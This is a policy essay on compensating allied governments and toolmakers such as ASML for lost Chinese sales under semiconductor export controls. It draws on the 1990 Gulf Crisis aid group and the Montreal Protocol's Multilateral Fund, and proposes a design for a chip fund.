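The US Treasury chaired the Gulf Crisis Financial Coordination Group, which began work in September 1990. The group concentrated on Egypt, Jordan and Turkey, which officials called the "frontline" states. The embargo and the crisis had cut their trade, tourism and income from citizens working abroad, and about a million Egyptians were returning home.

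Washington first wanted a single trust fund. Japan opposed this and preferred a separate support group for each recipient, which European governments also supported, according to internal memos in the World Bank's *Moeen Qureshi Files* (1990). Washington kept a joint group for all three countries and remained its chair, but each donor decided whom to pay and on what terms.

The same memos record an American estimate of what the three countries needed:

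| Country | Immediate need | Need in 1991 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | $0.9bn | $2.1bn | $3.0bn |
| Jordan | $0.5bn–0.6bn | $1.5bn | $2.0bn–2.1bn |
| Turkey | $1.4bn | $2.7bn | $4.1bn |
| **All three** | **$2.8bn–2.9bn** | **$6.3bn** | **$9.1bn–9.2bn** |

The immediate sums were for refugees, food and oil, so this estimate covered financing needs rather than lost exports. Other governments reached different totals. France estimated $6.3 billion for 1990 and 1991, while the European Community expected a $9 billion gap in the three countries' balance of payments. Egypt and Jordan announced their own loss estimates, which were much higher than earlier figures, according to MEES's *Four Countries Announce Official Estimates of Gulf Crisis Losses* (1990). Countries seeking aid had an incentive to estimate high, and the group had no agreed formula for checking their figures.

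Donors quickly pledged $10.4 billion for the three countries at a meeting on 5 November, a minister told the House of Lords (Hansard, the British parliamentary record, 1990). By mid-January 1991, pledges for all affected countries had reached $13.4 billion (Hansard, 1991). The Gulf states, which Iraq threatened most directly, had promised $8.8 billion of this, about two-thirds, and Japan $2 billion. Saudi Arabia could afford its share more easily because the crisis had raised the price of its oil.

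MEES's *Gulf Crisis Committee Has Paid Out $8.3mn* (1991), whose headline misprints billions as millions, reports that the donors had paid out $8.3 billion by mid-March, within about six months of starting. This was 59 percent of the $14.1 billion they had pledged by February.

Some of this aid came as loans rather than grants. Britain and Germany wanted donors to give grants, but Japan and Italy disagreed. Japan offered Egypt, Jordan and Turkey $600 million at 1 percent interest over 30 years. The European Community split $685 million into grants of $240 million for Egypt and $205 million for Jordan, and an interest-free loan of $240 million for Turkey, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Gulf War*. If Turkey repaid that loan in one sum after ten years and would otherwise have borrowed at 8 percent, the loan was worth about as much as a $130 million grant.

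### Who got less

Donors could choose their recipients, so politics could affect the payments. American officials said in September 1990 that Saudi Arabia wanted to give substantial sums to Egypt and Turkey but not to Jordan, whose government had stayed closer to Iraq. Saudi Arabia had also agreed to put $3 billion to $4 billion into a special US Treasury fund for countries such as Turkey and Jordan, according to MERIP's *Arab Economics After the Gulf War* (1991). Jordan also received European grants, so Saudi reluctance did not leave it without compensation.

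Countries outside the favoured three shared $3.1 billion, or 22 percent, of the $14.1 billion pledged by February. When Lord Kennet asked whether the money was reaching poor countries whose citizens had worked in Kuwait, the government replied that donors decided where their aid went (Hansard, 1991). Tunisia was not one of the three, though it too had published an estimate of its losses.

World Bank staff proposed up to $200 million in extra low-interest lending for Bangladesh and $75 million for Sri Lanka. One senior official, Moeen Qureshi, worried that the Bank would seem interested only in Egypt, Jordan and Turkey. The Bank's finance staff thought the other countries could absorb their costs in 1990 and that later costs were too uncertain to discuss seriously with donors.

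The payments were only one reason the embargo held well enough to stop Iraq from simply selling its oil through its neighbours. The Security Council had also made the ban binding, and a large military force was assembling in the region. Washington sought military and economic contributions together, so it is hard to tell whether a payment to Egypt compensated it for lost trade or rewarded its support for the coalition against Iraq. At a meeting on 11 March 1991, after the war, the donors agreed that their group had been highly useful and should keep tracking unpaid pledges, according to the World Bank's *Moeen Qureshi Files* (1991).

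The UN secretary-general took a less favourable view of Article 50, arguing in 1992 that states hurt by sanctions needed a realistic chance of getting help as well as a right to ask for it. He proposed that the Security Council arrange this with international lenders, both as a matter of fairness and to encourage states to cooperate. The Council responded by asking him for a report.

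## Would a fund on the Montreal model work for chip suppliers?

A fund could make allied governments more willing to restrict sales to China, but it could not copy the Montreal rules without changes. The Multilateral Fund mostly paid for factory conversions, which were one-time expenses documented by invoices. A chip fund would compensate for sales that never took place, possibly for decades, and the largest losses would fall on ASML, a very profitable Dutch company. The fund would work better as temporary insurance against the cost of new controls.

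### How large a payment has to be

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008) that a treaty has to attract members, make them comply and still demand a real change in behaviour. Doing only two of these is easy. For example, the coalition could keep the Netherlands in by letting ASML sell China an unlimited number of immersion machines, but the controls would then deny China little.

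Payments and penalties can persuade countries to accept stricter terms. A government has reason to join when:

Security gained by joining + payment + penalty avoided ≥ Chinese profit given up

The first term includes only the security that the country's own participation adds. The Netherlands benefits from Japan's controls whether or not it imposes its own, so this benefit gives it no reason to join.

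Suppose a country's toolmakers would give up $3 billion of profit a year, and its government values the added security at $1 billion.

| Penalty for refusing | Payment needed | Country's net gain or loss from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2bn | None |
| $1bn | $1bn | −$1bn |
| $2bn | None | −$2bn |

The country has just enough reason to join in all three cases. A $2 billion payment leaves it no worse off than before anyone asked it to join, but with a $2 billion penalty it is $2 billion worse off whether it joins or refuses.

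The payment needed may be smaller than a toolmaker's loss, because the government decides whether to join and many of ASML's shareholders live abroad. If a $3 billion loss for the company cost the Dutch economy only $1.5 billion in taxes, wages and investment income, a payment of $0.5 billion would be enough. A government that feared losing the company's headquarters might want more.

The other members can afford the payment if the country's controls are worth more to them than they pay. If the controls are worth $5 billion a year to them, they can pay $2 billion and still be $3 billion better off. If the controls are worth only $1.5 billion to them, they would refuse to pay, and rightly, because the controls would cost $3 billion and provide only $2.5 billion of security in total, including $1 billion for the country itself. A penalty could still force the country to adopt controls that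 cost more than they are worth.

Members also have to agree on who pays. If the United States got $3 billion of the $5 billion benefit, it would be willing to pay the whole $2 billion itself. If 25 countries each got $0.2 billion, none would pay the $2 billion alone, and each might hope the others would pay.

*Side-payments*, a computer-modelling study of climate agreements, found that one or two large emitters could start a group that grew to cover much of the world's emissions if the global benefits of cutting emissions were about three times the costs. The groups grew larger when new members also helped to pay. Nobody has measured the benefits of chip denial in this way, so it is unclear whether they would exceed the costs by a similar margin.

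CEPR's *Sanctions coalitions stronger together* calculates that the countries that sanctioned Russia in 2014 would have had to transfer $4.8 billion among themselves to equalise their losses. The United States would have paid the most, and Lithuania would have received 0.64 percent of its GDP. The economists who made the estimate doubted that governments would set up such a scheme, but one of them, Julian Hinz, said it could make coalitions more durable, according to idw, a German science news service.

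### Payments compared with penalties

The Montreal Protocol used both money and a trade ban to get countries to join. India joined in 1992 because members had promised it money and it was losing export markets as more countries joined the treaty's trade ban, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Tieszen's *The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund* (2010) quotes a judgement that money was the "dominant incentive" for China.

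A penalty costs the coalition nothing if the threat alone works. Barrett writes that, as of 2008, Montreal's members had never had to use their trade ban against a country that stayed out. Countries believed the threat because the members had their own reason to carry it out, which was to keep CFC production from moving abroad. Barrett warns that harsher threats are usually less believable.

The same is true of American threats against ASML. Washington could plausibly block ASML's sales to China, since American toolmakers would welcome that. A threat to cut off the American parts in all of ASML's machines is less plausible, because TSMC and Intel would then struggle to get the EUV machines they need to make chips for American companies.

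The MATCH Act would make the milder threat more believable by writing it into law, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* praises the bill for this reason. The bill's penalty also works differently from a fine. If the American rule stopped every sale that a Dutch rule would have stopped, the Netherlands would gain nothing by refusing to join, because it would lose the $3 billion either way. If the American rule missed some sales, the Netherlands would have a reason to stay out and keep them.

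This route would cost Washington little but would probably cause more resentment. In Policy Exchange's *Negotiating the next climate change treaty* (2009), Barrett objected to a similar design in a climate bill then before Congress. The bill would have required American officials to report each year on whether China and India had matched American standards, and let the president penalise imports from countries that had not. Barrett thought such one-sided judgements would lack legitimacy and could start a trade war. Under the MATCH Act, American officials would judge allied controls in much the same way.

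Penalties can also weaken over time. Every threat to use American parts against ASML gives it a reason to find other suppliers, although replacing its light sources would be very difficult. A change of policy in Washington could weaken them faster. According to Park, disagreement within the Trump administration over selling Nvidia chips to China has already raised doubts about American commitment.

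Payments also require trust between the countries. *Side Payments in World Politics* (Kapstein, 2025) argues that they work only when both sides make a binding agreement. But Princeton SPIA's *When Do Side Payments Between Countries Generate Positive Results* points out that little forces countries to keep such agreements. Congress could stop paying after one budget, or the Netherlands could take the money and approve more export licences.

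The ally takes the greater risk. If the money stops, the Dutch government can let ASML sell to China again, but some Chinese fabs may have switched to Chinese machines by then. The Dutch government would therefore want at least a year's payments in a shared account before its controls began.

Combining payments with penalties would be more stable than using either alone. In the example, a $2 billion payment would cover the country's loss, and even a small penalty would then make refusing clearly worse than joining. Barrett defends Montreal's trade ban on this basis, arguing that members could fairly threaten countries that stayed out because they had offered to cover the cost of joining and every member had a say in the rules.

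### Where the comparison with Montreal breaks down

| | Multilateral Fund | Chip fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Developing countries, for joining | Rich countries, mostly for staying in and doing more |
| What it pays for | Mainly the cost of converting or closing plants | Profit on sales that never happened |
| When payments end | When the plant has converted or closed | No natural end |
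| Who should join | Every country | Every supplier, but not China |

Countries that received money from Montreal's Multilateral Fund could argue that richer countries had caused most of the damage and could better afford to repair it. The Netherlands and Japan can't argue this, and both are rich enough to contribute to that fund. They can argue instead that they bear an unusually large share of the cost of protecting everyone. The participation condition works the same way for rich and poor countries, but voters may find a rich country's claim less sympathetic.

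A fund that pays countries to stay would also have to decide whether to pay for controls they already have. The Netherlands has refused since 2019 to license exports of EUV machines to China, and nobody paid it to do so, so it evidently found the restriction worthwhile or felt it had no choice. Paying for such controls now would cost a lot and deny China nothing more. But if the fund paid only for new controls, countries that acted early would get less than those that waited, and governments would learn to wait for an offer before restricting anything else.

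A chip fund would be slower and more contentious than the Montreal fund because it would pay for lost sales rather than new equipment. A foam factory can show an invoice for its new machine. ASML would have to show how many machines China would have bought, at what price, and how many of them it sold to other customers instead, and honest accountants could reach very different figures.

A chip fund could be much more expensive than the Multilateral Fund because it would have no end date. Paying $2 billion a year would add up to $20 billion in a decade, more than four times what the Multilateral Fund approved in its first 35 years. The chip fund would have to keep paying for the same restraint because a toolmaker can resume sales as soon as its government allows it, whereas a factory that has switched to a different foam has little reason to switch back.

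Excluding China also changes the bargaining. Under Montreal, each new member left outsiders with fewer countries to trade with, so staying out became less attractive. Chip denial makes staying out more attractive, because when one supplier leaves the Chinese market, the remaining suppliers can take its customers and charge more. The last country to join therefore gives up the most profit and can demand the highest payment, unless every supplier starts on the same day.

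China can also bid against the fund. If it threatened the country in the example with retaliation costing $1 billion a year, the payment needed would rise from $2 billion to $3 billion. Offering toolmakers higher prices could have the same effect. The fund's members would be competing with a government that wants the coalition to fail, which contributors to the Montreal fund never had to do.

### Why a fund might still be worth having

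A chip fund would handle far fewer claims than the Multilateral Fund, which has supported 144 countries and more than 10,000 projects, many of them at small factories. Most of the losses from new chip controls would fall on perhaps a dozen toolmakers, and the largest are listed companies with audited accounts. They have only a few major Chinese customers, so investigators could examine the important orders one by one.

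A payment of $2 billion a year would also be small next to other security spending, at less than 0.2 percent of the $1.15 trillion defence bill that the House passed in 2026. That would be a low price for stopping immersion sales to China if doing so is as important to American security as the MATCH Act's supporters believe.

CNAS calls allies' short-term pain from lost revenue "real but manageable" because demand for AI chips is growing fast. If that is right, a fixed yearly payment might be unnecessary, but insurance would still make sense. An insurance fund would pay out little or nothing if ASML can sell its machines elsewhere, and more if the AI boom ends and the machines go unsold. Washington could show confidence in future demand by agreeing to cover the loss if the boom ended.

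Having to pay into the fund would give American officials a reason to choose their controls more carefully. They now decide which machines to restrict while other countries bear much of the cost. If a ban on an older type of machine would cost the fund $500 million a year and barely slow China down, officials would have a reason to drop it.

A fund could also ease the Dutch complaint about who controls Dutch exports if it gave the Netherlands both money and a vote on the controls. But Washington might find the vote harder to accept than the cost.

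### How claims could grow

Countries received far less from the Montreal members than they asked for. Early estimates put China's needs at $1.4 billion and India's at almost $2 billion, according to Tieszen. By July 2009 China had received $851 million, a third of what the Fund had spent. India later received about a third of what it requested for closing its CFC plants. The early estimates may have been honest, but both countries had a strong incentive to overstate their needs.

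A badly designed payment can also encourage the activity it is meant to stop. Barrett describes how a carbon-credit scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, paid factories to destroy HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants. Ending the emissions would have cost less than €100 million, but the credits cost about €4.6 billion more. Factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant and therefore more waste gas.

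Toolmakers could respond in a similar way. If the fund based payments on orders at the time of a ban, a company would want as many Chinese orders as possible beforehand. If no deposit was required, its customers would have little reason to refuse, even if they didn't expect to receive the machines. The fund should count deliveries and payments from before anyone proposed the ban, and ignore later orders.

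Full compensation would also weaken a toolmaker's incentive to find new customers. Suppose it has lost $1 billion of profit and could recover $400 million by selling machines in Taiwan. If the fund covers its whole remaining loss, the company's profit is the same whether or not it makes those sales. If the fund covers 70 percent, the sales leave it $120 million better off.

### Subsidy law

World trade rules would probably treat compensation to a toolmaker as a subsidy, but would not necessarily forbid it. Under the WTO's *Agreement on Subsidies and Countervailing Measures*, a subsidy is a financial contribution from a government that benefits the recipient. The definition includes government payments into a "funding mechanism", so pooling the money would not avoid the rules. Most of the restrictions apply only to subsidies limited to certain companies or industries, which would include a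 scheme for toolmakers.

The agreement bans subsidies that depend on export performance, including those tied in practice to "actual or anticipated" exports or export earnings. A rival could argue that a payment based on a company's expected sales to China breaks this rule. The fund's members could reply that they are paying the company not to export, and that the payment shrinks when the company exports more to other countries. The members' argument seems stronger, but the wording leaves room for a dispute.

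A country can challenge even a permitted subsidy if it harms that country's industry. If ASM International used its compensation to cut prices in Taiwan and took an order from Applied Materials, the United States could complain. It would have to show real harm, such as lost sales or significantly lower prices. If it won and the Netherlands didn't fix the problem within six months, the WTO could authorise American countermeasures in proportion to the damage. A challenge over immersion machines is less likely because ASML has only one allied competitor.

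How the money reaches a company could also matter. The WTO agreement's definition of a limited subsidy refers to companies within the paying government's jurisdiction. Read literally, the definition might not cover an American payment made directly to ASML's Dutch parent, but it would clearly cover the same money if the Dutch government passed it on.

The Netherlands would also need to satisfy the European Commission, which polices aid from EU governments to companies. EU treaty rules (Article 107(2)(b)) allow aid that compensates for damage from "exceptional occurrences". After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Commission accepted that this could cover damage from sanctions and from Russia's response to them. The Commission's *Temporary Crisis and Transition Framework for State Aid measures* (2023) requires governments to notify the Commission before granting such aid. According to the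 law firm Ashurst, the damage must result directly from the event, and the aid must not exceed the damage.

Dutch officials could cite this as a precedent, but their case would be weaker. The sanctions followed an invasion that EU companies could do nothing about, whereas governments have planned and discussed chip controls for years, in peacetime. EU courts also read exceptions to the ban on state aid narrowly. The argument would be easier to make if Washington suddenly imposed a rule on ASML than if the Dutch government agreed to one in return for money.

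Paying only one company would be less of an obstacle. Ryanair challenged Sweden's pandemic aid to its rival SAS because other airlines had suffered too, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected the challenge. According to Lexxion's *Compensation for Damage*, the Commission had approved the aid on condition that Sweden later check that it had not overpaid. A Dutch scheme would need similar checks, and ASML might have to return money if it later found other buyers.

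### Paying a profitable company

The public might accept these payments more readily if they went to governments. A US payment to the Netherlands for its part in a common defence policy is easier to defend than one to ASML's shareholders. CEPR's economists similarly compare the transfers in their model with NATO spending targets. The Dutch government could use some of the money for workers and suppliers who had lost business, and pay ASML less than its full loss.

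Conditions on the company could also help. The European Commission expected EU governments to ban dividends and bonuses at firms they rescued from serious financial trouble caused by the war in Ukraine. A dividend ban would be hard to justify for ASML, which is far from needing a rescue, but the Dutch government could require the company to spend its compensation on research or on its Dutch suppliers.

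These measures would not satisfy American toolmakers such as Applied Materials, because the US government would still be sending money to a country whose toolmakers had faced looser rules. The fund could treat American and allied firms equally by requiring every country to bear some of its own losses before it receives money.

### A design that could work

The fund should pay governments only for controls that its members adopt together after it starts. It should cover goods already made for a barred customer, servicing contracts that the new controls end, and lost profit on new machines as calculated by a formula agreed in advance. Governments could pass the money on to companies but would have to limit each company's compensation to 70 percent of its loss.

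The formula needs a baseline that stockpiling can't easily distort. Suppose a toolmaker sold 20 machines a year in China for three years, then 60 and 40 in the next two as customers prepared for a ban. The average of the last two years is 50 machines, but the average over all five is 32. At $30 million of profit per machine, the longer baseline cuts the starting claim from $1.5 billion a year to $960 million. The company would then deduct its replacement sales. Sales made after the ban was first publicly proposed should not count toward the baseline. For the MATCH Act's controls, the cut-off would be 2 April 2026.

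Each country could bear losses up to 0.08 percent of its GDP before the fund paid anything. For the Netherlands that is about $1 billion, so on a $3 billion loss the fund would pay it $2 billion, the amount in the earlier example. If ASML bore the whole loss, the Dutch government could pay the company up to $2.1 billion. The American threshold would be roughly $25 billion, more than the combined revenue of Applied Materials, Lam and KLA from China, so any compensation for American toolmakers would have to come from Washington.

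Japan would probably object to this threshold. Even if Tokyo Electron lost all its Chinese sales, its lost profit at a 45 percent margin would be only about 0.09 percent of Japan's GDP. Japan would therefore receive very little unless its other toolmakers also lost a lot. It might still join if the fund also covered Chinese retaliation, which worries it more.

Contributions could not follow Montreal's scale exactly. Under its 22 percent limit, the United States would pay at most $440 million of a $2 billion payment, and the other members would have to pay $1.56 billion for controls that the United States had asked for. The United States could instead pay half, and the other members could split the rest in proportion to national income. The Netherlands should also contribute in years when it makes no claim.

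Montreal's voting rules would be more useful. The treaty's members need the same double majority to tighten limits on chemicals already covered as the Fund's committee needs to approve a grant, according to the Ozone Secretariat's handbook. The chip fund could require separate majorities of the countries that mainly pay and those that mainly lose sales. This would give the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea real influence over which controls the fund covered. Members would vote on the controls and the formula, and independent auditors would calculate the payments, so that governments didn't have to negotiate each claim.

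Payments should fall each year and end after five years, the same period as the MATCH Act. If they started at $2 billion and fell by $400 million a year, the total would be $6 billion. The decline is justified because toolmakers can find other customers over time and would have lost some Chinese business to local rivals anyway. But the falling payments would keep the country in the coalition only if the profit it was giving up also fell, from $3 billion in the first year to $1.4 billion in the fifth. If that profit fell more slowly, the members would have to pay more, threaten a penalty or let the controls lapse.
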